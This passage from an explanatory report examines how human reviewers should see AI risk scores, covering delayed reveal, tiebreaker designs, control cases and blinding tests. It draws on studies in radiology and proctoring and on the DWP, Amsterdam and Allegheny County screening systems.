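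Anchoring was also weak for critical findings, where mistakes would have been most serious. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the AI from the start and 65% when they saw it later. For non-critical findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that people put more effort into critical diagnoses. If so, showing the AI's output later may help least on cases that reviewers already take seriously.

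The AI in that experiment could not explain its output, whereas today's language models can discuss a case and criticise the reviewer's answer. Everett's trial tested such a system with 70 US physicians, who were randomised either to use the AI from the start or to answer first and then consult it. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85% on average and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test that mattered most for patients, physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

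In these results, delayed reveal did not make physicians more accurate and may have made their most important decisions worse. However, the physicians who answered first consulted an AI that had seen their answers and often repeated their diagnoses. An AI that kept its own analysis separate might have given them more new information. Both groups still scored much higher with the AI than the 75% that the answer-first physicians scored before consulting it.

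*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment with physicians, who diagnosed most accurately when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, less accurately when they saw it with the clinical information, and least accurately without it. Those who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The participants thought aloud as they worked, which may have made them engage with the AI's reasoning more than they would in a busy clinic.

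Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, also found a benefit from delaying the AI's help. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings, with an AI assisting either from the start or as a quality check afterwards. The later check produced better counts of awakenings, the most important figure clinically, but it took longer, and most participants preferred having help from the start. With eight participants, the evidence is suggestive at best.

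The information the AI provides after the reveal may matter more than the order. Fogliato's radiologists saw only a percentage and perhaps a triangle, and they made little use of either when the reveal was delayed. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the physicians who did best engaged with the AI's reasons. In Kraft's experiment, an AI that showed the basis for its output during the later check improved the marking of individual awakenings by about 30% over one that did not. This pattern comes mostly from comparing different studies, so differences between tasks or participants could also explain it.

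Committing to a judgment first might also help over time by keeping reviewers in practice, but an early test of that idea is not encouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 552 American adults to different ways of checking health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first and another saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 participants judged new claims without the AI. The odds of a correct judgment were 21% lower after evidence-first practice than after answer-first practice, though the interval just included no difference. The two versions also differed in whether people committed to an answer, revised it and received feedback, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of commitment.

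### Whether people revise enough

Showing reviewers the AI's output after they have made a provisional decision can improve that decision only if they are willing to change it. In Fogliato's study, the eight radiologists revised 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and changed their minds in about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed.

They probably should have changed their minds more often. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists' final diagnoses on 90%, and the two still disagreed on 11%. For all three figures to hold, the AI must have been right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5% of findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. ("Right" here means matching at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had labelled each image earlier.)

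When radiologists who had committed first reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who had seen the AI from the start, so they weren't resolving these disagreements in some other way. Those who had committed first also found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, and cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

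Everett's physicians were more willing to revise. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They had received a written comparison that showed where they and the AI differed and criticised both sides. Their task also made revision easier, since they could add a diagnosis to a list without retracting a "no".

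In the pathology experiment described earlier, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own, but they had made their estimates two weeks before, so they had no recent answer to defend. The veterinary radiologists had a revision rate of 5%. The difference suggests that people are less open to advice when they have just committed to an answer, though the tasks were too different to establish this.

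Rosbach and colleagues also set a time limit for half of the pathology images in each round. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgments for wrong AI advice more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their answers were further from the truth. Experts working alone were less accurate under time pressure, and the AI made up for some of that loss. Experts who were more experienced or had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less. An agency that adds a second screen without allowing more time could therefore get a rushed first judgment followed by heavy reliance on the score.

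Asking for a probability at both steps would let officials move only partway toward the score. It would also let the overseer calculate the weight of advice from the log and spot officials who always ignore the score or always copy it. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the score, so the overseer should count those claims separately. These weights measure how far officials move, but checking whether they were right to move requires cases with known outcomes, as in the switching test described earlier.

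Fogliato and colleagues propose two ways to make reviewers take disagreement with the AI more seriously without hiding its output. Reviewers could write down their reasons for rejecting a confident AI judgment on a critical finding, or a second radiologist could give an opinion. The second option is close to full separation, except that the first reviewer has seen the AI's answer.

### Letting a second person break ties

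Keeping the reviewer's and the AI's judgments fully separate avoids relying on anyone to change their mind. In Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person judges the case unaided, and that judgment is final.

Let p_H be the chance that a person is right and p_AI the chance that the AI is right. If both people are equally accurate and everyone's errors are independent, the chance that the tree gives the right answer is:

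p_H·p_AI + p_H²(1 − p_AI) + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·p_H

The first term covers cases that the person and the AI both get right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the AI and the tiebreaker are right. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7² × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826

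The tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI. The first person and the AI disagree, and so need a tiebreaker, in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases.

The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, except that the tree skips the third vote when it cannot matter. Some algebra then shows when the tree is worth using, on the same assumptions. It beats a single unaided person only if the AI is right more than half the time on the cases in the queue. It beats the AI alone only if:

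(p_H / (1 − p_H))² > p_AI / (1 − p_AI)

If the people are right 70% of the time, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is below about 84.5%. The tree loses this advantage as models improve, unless the people improve too.

The benefits agency would fail the first condition if it used the tree only on flagged claims. In the earlier example, 230 of the 300 flagged claims are honest. If officials judge 90% of claims correctly, one official working alone would refuse 23 honest claimants and miss 7 frauds. Under the tree, the first official would disagree with the flag on 214 of the 300 claims, which would then go to a tiebreaker. The agency would refuse about 44 honest claimants and miss about one fraud. It would make more mistakes overall, even with 71% more readings, because the model's flag would count as an equal vote on claims where it is usually wrong.

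Berger and colleagues tested the tree on the ten datasets described earlier. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI advice and worked out what the tree would have decided for each pair. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

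In three of the datasets, people had recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, as they would under delayed reveal. The tree's advantage in these datasets was 5.8 points for predicting rearrest, 4.6 for spotting deepfakes and 4.7 for judging skin lesions. The last figure comes from only 24 images and could be due to chance. The other two results suggest that tiebreakers can recover accuracy that people lose by sticking to their first answers.

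The gain comes from how each method handles disagreement between the first person and the AI:

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Final answer right, AI advice shown | Final answer right, separate tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, agreed with the AI's correct judgments twice as often as people who saw the advice did, but they rejected its wrong judgments only 47% of the time, compared with 80%. The tree performed better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

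Tiebreakers did badly when the AI was wrong because people and AI tend to find the same cases difficult. The formula doesn't account for this. If the tiebreaker in the worked example is right at the rates in the table, instead of 70% of the time, the tree's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 79.6%. That is slightly below the AI's own 80% but above the 75.4% that people would reach if they saw the AI's advice and switched at the average rates.

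An agency that worries mainly about rare but serious AI errors has reason to be wary of the tree. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less often than people working alone. Overall, the tree does better with a good tiebreaker. When the tiebreaker was among the most accurate third of people, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the least accurate first reviewers and 5.6 points for the most accurate. It did slightly worse than AI advice when the tiebreaker was among the least accurate third.

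All of these results come from recombining existing data, and Berger and colleagues have not run the tree as a live trial. The people whose judgments served as tiebreaks did not know they were settling a dispute, and those whose judgments came first did not know anyone else might review the case. In a working office, tiebreakers might take more care because they know the case is difficult, and first reviewers might take less because someone else may catch their mistakes.

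### Making reviewers find their own evidence

Some reviewers need to see flags to work efficiently. A proctor checking a recorded online exam would have to watch the whole session to form an opinion before seeing which moment the software flagged. Duolingo kept flags visible to the proctors of its online English test and changed what it asked of them. Angel Ortmann Lee, an engineer on the test's security team, describes the change in a conference talk, *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (AI Engineer, 2026).

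One of Duolingo's detectors looks for copy-typing, in which a test taker types out existing text instead of composing an answer. The company's researchers added fake copy-typing alerts at specific moments in past sessions where nobody had cheated, then gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the fake alerts, although they regularly scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks. The experiment did not change any test taker's result.

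Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines without changing the detector or the screen. The new version described an AI signal as a preliminary alert and left the final decision to the proctor. It also required the proctor to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. Under the new guidelines, proctors rejected 71% of fabricated alerts, up from 50%. They also rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%.

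For every 100 false alerts, the new guidelines would prevent 21 wrong accusations, and for every 100 genuine ones they would miss 4 more cheats. They reduce the total number of errors if more than 16% of alerts are false (4 / (21 + 4)). AI Engineer notes that the researchers ran the two studies one after the other and did not randomly assign the guidelines, so differences between the proctors or sessions may have contributed. Proctors under the new guidelines still upheld 29% of false alerts. A stricter design could show the proctor the suspicious moment without revealing what the software suspected, so that the proctor would have to notice the copy-typing unprompted.

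Lee also recommends recording separately whether the software detected something correctly and whether what it detected was a violation. If a detector mistakes a hearing aid for headphones, the proctor should not penalise the test taker, but the detector was right that there was a headphone-like object. If the proctor could only record a single "no", the detection would be logged as wrong. The benefits agency has the same problem if its model flags a newly opened bank account and the official finds an innocent reason for it. The log should record both that the model correctly flagged the account and that the claim was honest.

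### What each order costs

Showing the AI's output from the start is usually the quickest option. Everett's physicians averaged 631 seconds per case that way and 688 seconds when they answered first, a difference that chance could explain. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions to answer first raised that group's average to 723 seconds, 15% more than the group that saw the AI's output from the start. Fogliato's radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both conditions, although those who answered first felt that the AI slowed them down.

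A review of software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans leaves the effect on reading time just as uncertain. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, estimated that the software added 78 seconds per scan when radiologists read the scan alone first, and saved 11 seconds when they saw its marks from the start. Neither change was statistically significant. The interval for the second estimate runs from about eight minutes saved to about eight minutes added, so that estimate is almost useless for planning.

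An agency can limit the extra time by opening the second screen only when the official's answer differs from the model's output. Fogliato and colleagues mention a similar design, in which reviewers return later to only the disputed findings. The agency would lose little, because people rarely change an answer that already matches the AI's.

Full separation requires more staff rather than more time per reading. Berger and colleagues report that the tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, although their table of costs puts the lowest rate at 20%, for experts judging growths seen during colonoscopy. A hundred cases would therefore take between 120 and 149 human readings. That is a large increase for an office where one person now decides each case, and the tiebreakers should be among its most accurate people. A breast screening programme where two radiologists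 already read every scan would need fewer readings than it does now.

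## Building a queue that does not give the flag away

Delayed reveal and full separation both require reviewers to open a case without knowing the model's output. If the benefits agency sends its officials only flagged claims, they already know part of that output, and hiding the score conceals only how far a claim was above the threshold. In the example of 10,000 claims, 1% of all claims are fraudulent but 23% of flagged ones are, so an official who finds fraud in nearly one in four files will soon realise, without being told, that the files were selected.

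The usual fix is to add control cases, which are claims the model did not flag. Officials then cannot infer that a claim was flagged just because it is in the queue, and the agency gets a sample of unflagged claims to check for fraud the model missed.

### How many control cases to add

Suppose the agency adds 300 randomly chosen unflagged claims to the 300 flagged ones as controls. Officials now have twice as many claims to check, and an official who knows about the controls can infer only that each claim has an even chance of having been flagged. Of the 9,700 unflagged claims, 30 are fraudulent, so the controls will contain on average about one fraudulent claim that the flagging missed (300 × 30 / 9,700 = 0.93).

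| Controls added | Claims to check | Share flagged | Share fraudulent | Missed frauds expected among controls | Missed frauds still possible if controls contain none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 75% | 18% | 0.3 | 291 |
| 300 | 600 | 50% | 12% | 0.9 | 97 |
| 900 | 1,200 | 25% | 6% | 2.8 | 32 |
| 2,700 | 3,000 | 10% | 3% | 8.4 | 11 |

The last column uses a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If a share p of unflagged claims is fraudulent, the chance that n random ones contain no fraud is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no fraud among 300 controls is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a fraud rate as high as 3/300, or 1%. That would be 97 of the 9,700 unflagged claims. The true number in the example is 30, and even then the controls would contain no fraud about 40% of the time. One clean batch is weak evidence that the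 model misses little, although an agency can pool its controls over many months. (Very rare problems need far larger samples.)

Controls are a poor way to catch fraud. At £50 a check, the agency would spend £15,000 on 300 controls to catch about one fraud worth £1,000. Controls also expose honest claimants to officials' mistakes. If officials judge 90% of claims correctly, they will wrongly refuse 23 honest people among the flagged claims and about 30 more among the controls. Without controls, the agency would have paid those 30 without a check. It could prevent most of these extra errors by sending each refused control to a second official before the refusal takes effect. It would also have to send some refused flagged claims, or the second official would know that every file was a control. Controls are worth the expense only if blinding improves decisions on the flagged claims, or if the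 agency needs a fair measure of the model.

### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP runs a queue of this kind for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. It paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. DWP does not tell officials which requests its model has referred or show them the risk ratings. Officials also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. DWP says it includes this sample to find frauds that the model missed and to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports an existing suspicion.

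In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) analysed 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud software and found that DWP had described the same arrangement to requesters, with low-risk claims going to caseworkers without their knowledge. DWP has since put the design on a public website, so any official can read that some referrals come from a model. The blind now depends on officials being unable to tell which ones. DWP also has other fraud controls that hold back advances. If the same officials handle those claims, a referral could have come from any of several sources, which makes the model's referrals harder to pick out.

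### Measuring the model with blinded verdicts

DWP reports that its model is 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as random selection. The figure is a ratio of two refusal rates:

ratio = share of high-risk requests that officials refuse / share of randomly selected requests that officials refuse

Because DWP judges its model by officials' decisions, the ratio depends on what officials know. Suppose the model were worthless, and officials who knew nothing about its flags refused 5% of both high-risk and random requests, giving a ratio of 1. If seeing the flags made officials suspicious enough to refuse 15% of the high-risk requests, the ratio would rise to 3, and the worthless model would look as good as DWP says its model is.

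Officials' ordinary mistakes, by contrast, lower the ratio. In the 10,000-claim example, fraud is 23 times as common among flagged claims as among all claims. Officials who are right 90% of the time would refuse 86 of the 300 flagged claims, or 29%. They would also refuse about 11% of a random sample, nearly all of them honest people, so the ratio would be only 2.7. A ratio close to 3 could therefore come from an excellent model and fallible officials, or from a mediocre model and accurate officials.

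The ratio also does not show how much fraud the model misses. If officials' verdicts were perfect, the share of all fraud that the model caught would be the ratio multiplied by the share of requests it flagged. A model with a ratio of 2.9 that flagged 3% of requests would catch about 9% of the fraud. DWP's fairness assessment does not give the share of requests that its model flags.

The assessment is also unclear about the random sample. It says that DWP combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk advances "in equal proportions". If this means half of each, and officials refuse a share h of the high-risk requests and a share l of the low-risk ones, the ratio is:

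h / ((h + l) / 2) = 2h / (h + l)

This can never exceed 2, even if officials refuse no low-risk requests. DWP reached 2.9, so it must either have weighted the results to reflect all requests or have used "equal proportions" to mean that it drew the same fraction of each group. Either way, the mix of high-risk and control claims in an official's daily queue remains unknown.

DWP's December 2025 transparency record repeats the description of the blind but withholds the scale of use. Neither document reports a test of whether officials can pick out the model's referrals. Both predate DWP's July 2026 letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness. DWP argues that details of its models could help fraudsters. That is a good reason to keep the model's inputs secret, but a fraudster would learn little from knowing how often officials correctly guess which referrals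 came from the model.

DWP could use the controls to estimate how common fraud is. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, says the department has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent. A random sample with blinded verdicts is close to such a programme, though the sample may be too small for a precise figure, or the officials' checks too brief.

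Blinded verdicts also matter for training the next version of the model. According to a heavily redacted DWP data protection assessment, the department trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged fraudulent or not. If officials' verdicts followed the flags, retraining on those verdicts would teach the model to reproduce its own flags. Verdicts on random controls also add claims that nobody had a reason to doubt, which records of past suspicions lack.

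### Objections to DWP's model

Much of the criticism concerns whom the model flags, which blinding the officials cannot change. DWP's own figures show that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and that officials refused about the same share of referrals in each group. The model referred 55- to 65-year-olds 2.8 times as often as 35- to 44-year-olds, but officials refused the older group's referrals only 0.58 times as often. A referral that ends in approval typically delays payment by a day, so honest non-UK nationals and honest older claimants were more likely to wait.

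The finding about age is more credible because officials did not see the flags. If they had been following the model, they would probably have refused more older claimants, which would have hidden the problem. But officials still see the rest of the file. Equal refusal rates for two nationalities could mean that the model's flags were equally sound for both, or that the flags were weaker for one group and officials made up the difference by treating that group more harshly. Hiding the flag does not help rule out the second possibility.

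DWP plans to retrain the model, but campaigners want it to go further. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* demands a halt to any tool with unexplained bias and accuses the department of hiding how it selects people. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained that analysis through a freedom of information request. The charity's earlier *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* complained of "scant detail" about safeguards.

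Others question the model's savings and fairness. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused. DWP would not say whether this exceeded the model's cost. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", because it lacks the data to check for bias by race or gender.

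The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which has monitored the rights of EU citizens in the UK since Brexit, took a more favourable view. In August 2026, its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* concluded that DWP has effective safeguards against unnecessary bias, and the IMA closed the matter without further action. DWP had satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Outsiders cannot examine part of the evidence because it was classified. The conclusion covers only citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and does not address age. It is also compatible with the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, because a model that does not use nationality can still flag one nationality more often if its other inputs are correlated with nationality.

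Parliament has had little more success in getting numbers. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals had been right. DWP replied in October 2026 that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. This is consistent with the advances model, which refers claims to an official for checking and not to the fraud investigators. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department is now testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Staff will again make all the decisions, but if their queue contains only the model's choices, they will know that the model selected every claim they see.

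### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to prevent over-reliance on a similar model without hiding its output. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, describes a pilot of the "Smart Check" model between April and July 2023. The model used 15 pieces of data, such as housing, income and assets, to label each application for social assistance as worth investigating or not. Staff could see which data led to the label. The city wrote work instructions to discourage too much trust in the model and trained employees to use its output.

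It also split the decision among three people. An employee of the enforcement department checked whether a labelled application deserved an investigation. If so, a colleague investigated it and gave an opinion, and someone in the income department made the final decision. Applications without the label went straight to the income department, whose staff could still ask for an investigation.

Blinding would have been difficult in this process. The first employee had to know about the label to check it, and every application that reached the enforcement department through the model had one. An employee who could see the reasons could reject a label based on an out-of-date address, which a blinded official at DWP could not do. But Amsterdam relied on instructions and training to keep that employee's judgment independent, and evidence from other fields suggests that these help only partly. Duolingo's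 proctors still upheld 29% of fabricated alerts after the company rewrote its guidelines.

The register lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023 and has no information on whether the instructions worked. No one has compared the two designs on the same claims, so the choice between them has to depend on the reviewer's task. DWP officials decide whether to pay, which they can do without knowing about the flag, but Amsterdam's first employee had to judge whether the model was right and so needed to know about it.

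### How the mix changes judgment

Adding controls makes fraud rarer in the queue, and people judge a case differently depending on how common they expect problems to be. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They did not tell the radiologists how many cancers to expect. They compared their decisions with those other radiologists had made about the same scans in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

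| Reading | Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched list, no AI | 307 | 124 | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched list, AI visible | 284 | 53 | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually noticed how many scans showed cancer and became more willing to recall patients. If so, radiologists who read a list that AI has selected as high-risk may make the same shift, even if the hospital hides every score. Seeing the AI's output partly reversed this shift in the study, because the AI's threshold came from ordinary screening. Hiding the output from radiologists who read a high-risk list could therefore remove a useful corrective.

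The comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence. Different radiologists made the original decisions, and they could consult biopsy history and reported symptoms. The study radiologists had neither those records nor earlier images, and their false alarms sent nobody for a biopsy. Half the women in the study had cancer, which is a far higher share of real problems than in most real queues. It is safer to assume a smaller shift for a queue in which 12% or 23% of cases are real problems.

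It can be reasonable to act more readily when problems are common. Suppose a claim contains a document that is five times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. The document raises the chance of fraud to about 60% in a queue of only flagged claims, where 23% are fraudulent, and to about 40% in a queue that is half controls. An official who refuses any claim more likely fraudulent than not would correctly apply that rule by refusing the claim in the first queue and approving it in the second.

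But an official who cannot tell the two groups apart must start by assuming a 12% chance of fraud for every claim. This is too low for flagged claims, where the figure is 23%, and far too high for controls, where it is 0.3%. Blinding therefore makes officials too lenient with flagged claims and too harsh with controls. The agency also sets how strict its officials will be when it chooses how many controls to add, even if it does not mean to. It could tell them what share of the queue usually turns out to be fraudulent, so that they do not have to guess, without revealing anything about a particular claim.

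Diluting the queue with controls could also make officials less watchful. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Benefits officials read documents more slowly, so the effect may be smaller, but an agency that adds many controls should check whether its officials start to miss more fraud.

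### Order and other leaks

If officials work through claims from the highest score to the lowest, the order tells them roughly how each claim scored, even when the agency hides the scores. Itiel Dror and colleagues showed in 2012 that this kind of ordering can influence reviewers. They studied computer searches of fingerprint databases, which return a list of candidate prints ranked by similarity. They put 3,680 such lists, each with 15 candidates, into the normal casework of 23 examiners, and varied where the true match appeared. Examiners were more likely to miss the match when it was far down the list. They were also more likely to declare a false match near the top, even when the true one appeared lower down. They had presumably learned from experience that the computer's first few candidates were the most likely to match, so they treated a candidate's rank like a score.

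The remedy is to shuffle the list, or to sort claims by the time they arrived. This delays urgent cases, so a hospital might instead divide scans into a few bands of urgency and add controls to each. Other cues need their own remedies:

- The route to the official. In Amsterdam, only labelled applications went from the model to the enforcement department. Flagged claims and controls should reach the same people through the same inbox.
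- The status of the payment. If the agency holds payment on flagged claims but has already paid the controls, the account record gives the flag away. Holding payment on both closes the leak at the cost of delaying more honest claimants.
- The referral note. Every claim needs the same wording, with no reason that applies only to flagged ones.
- Feedback. Officials who hear later about the outcomes of flagged claims, but never about controls, can learn to recognise the difference.
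- Access to other systems. An official may be able to open the score elsewhere or ask a colleague who can see it, so the agency should restrict access to the score and log who opens it.

The hardest leak to close is that officials can guess the flag from the type of case. If the model mostly flags people over 55, they will notice that the younger claimants in their queue are usually controls. The agency could choose controls that resemble the flagged claims, but these would no longer represent all unflagged claims, so it would need to weight the results. If it checks 1 in 10 unflagged claims from older people and 1 in 50 from younger people, each fraud it finds among the older controls counts as 10 missed frauds, and each one among the younger controls counts as 50. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a single fraud among the younger controls changes it by 50.

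These measures don't require the agency to hide that it uses a model. Officials can know that a model is involved, as the law may require, and that the queue includes controls, without knowing which claims the model flagged.

### Testing whether officials can guess

The simplest test of the blind is to ask. After deciding a claim, an official says whether the model probably flagged it, probably did not, or is impossible to guess. The statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index for such answers in 2004, for use in clinical trials:

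Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers

Suppose officials answer the question for 200 flagged claims and get 110 right, get 50 wrong and are unsure about 40. The index is (110 − 50) / 200, or 0.30. It would be 1 if every guess were right, 0 if right and wrong guesses were equal in number, and −1 if every guess were wrong. With 200 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.42, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The interval should be wider if only a few officials gave the answers, since one person's guesses tend to be similar.

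An index of 0.30 does not by itself show a leak, because officials may just tend to answer "flagged", so the agency also needs to calculate the index for controls. If officials give the same answers about 200 controls, they will be right 50 times and wrong 110 times, for an index of −0.30. The two indexes then sum to zero, and officials have shown no ability to tell the groups apart. If the index is 0.30 for both groups, officials can partly tell which claims the model flagged.

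Even then, the blind may be intact. An official who has just found a forged tenancy agreement will guess that the model flagged the claim, and will usually be right, because the model is good at finding fraud. Suppose an official reviews the queue of 300 flagged claims and 300 controls, recognises every fraud, has no other clue, and guesses "flagged" only for the frauds. The official is right about 70 flagged claims and wrong about 230, for an index of −0.53. Among the controls, the official is right about 299 and wrong about one, for an index of 0.99. The average is 0.23, although no information about the flags has leaked.

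Drug trials have the same difficulty. Patients who recover tend to guess that they received the drug, so correct guesses may mean that the drug works rather than that the blinding failed. Partly because of such doubts, the 2010 revision of CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, stopped asking researchers to report how well their blinding had worked.

A benefits agency can reduce the problem by comparing officials' guesses only among claims that received the same verdict. Suppose officials approve 210 flagged claims and 270 controls. If they guess "flagged" for 30% of each group, there is no sign of a leak. If they guess "flagged" for 50% of the flagged claims and 30% of the controls, something besides the verdict is influencing them. That could be the evidence rather than a leak, since an honest claim that the model flagged may look odder than one it passed. If officials record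 a probability of fraud with each decision, the agency can make a finer comparison, between claims that looked equally suspicious to them.

If officials make the guess before opening the file, the evidence inside can't influence it. This method detects leaks from the order of the queue or the wording of the referral, but not from anything inside the file. Asking for guesses may also prompt officials to look for clues, so the agency should ask only occasionally.

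To settle the matter more firmly, the agency could run an experiment with past claims, randomly placing each one near the top of the queue for some officials and near the bottom for others. The evidence in the file would be the same, so a consistent difference in guesses could come only from the position. A difference in verdicts would matter more, because a cue that officials notice but ignore does no harm.

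Officials can also explain their guesses in a few words. If an official writes "It was near the top of the list," the agency knows to fix the order of the list. An explanation such as "The landlord's signature looked copied" suggests that the official was reading the file.

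## Choosing who in a chain of reviewers sees the score

A benefit claim may pass from the official who first opens it to a fraud investigator, and later to someone who hears an appeal. If the agency shows the score to only some of these people, it can use the score and still get a judgment that does not depend on it. A child-welfare office in Pennsylvania has worked this way since 2016.

### Screeners and investigators in Allegheny County

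Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports that a child may be in danger. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, but staff may dismiss reports of other problems, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. A call screener gathers information about the family and makes a recommendation. A supervisor then decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation.

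The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows both of them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. The model uses records that screeners could already look up but struggled to weigh in the time they had, such as jail bookings and earlier reports about the family. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), staff without the tool had dismissed one in four of the reports that the model rated as highest risk and investigated nearly half of those it rated lowest.

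An investigator from a regional office then visits the home, speaks to people such as teachers and relatives, and decides with a supervisor whether to open a case for services. Neither of them sees the score, and nor do the caseworkers who take over afterwards. In a 2024 review of research on the tool, Allegheny County DHS explains that the score therefore cannot affect the assessment of maltreatment or the decision to open a case or remove a child. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might take a nearly empty fridge for neglect when the parents planned to shop the next day. The county also restricts access to limit the stigma for families who get a high score by mistake.

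The highest scores trigger what the county first called a "mandatory screen-in" and now calls the high-risk protocol. The screener sees a notice instead of the score, and the software selects an investigation by default. Supervisors can override the default and often do. Under the first version of the tool, they screened in 61% of "mandatory" reports and 31% of low-scoring ones.

An investigator who isn't shown the score can still infer something about it from having received the report. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that a report had a "mandatory" score or a low one. Learning that the supervisor screened it in changes the odds to 61 to 31 in favor of "mandatory", or about two to one. If supervisors had followed every "mandatory" notice, the odds would be 100 to 31, so their overrides make the score harder to guess. The file may reveal more, since a high score is one likely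 reason for a trivial-looking allegation to reach an investigator.

The office layout reduces another kind of leak. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) note in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that screeners work in a central office and have little chance to meet the investigators.

### What the blind allowed evaluators to conclude

The county commissioned two researchers at Stanford University to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the county began using the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) with about 34,000 reported afterward (December 2016 to May 2018). They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again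 within 60 days. The share of accurate decisions rose when the county began using the tool. Part of the improvement later faded, and it faded faster for Black children.

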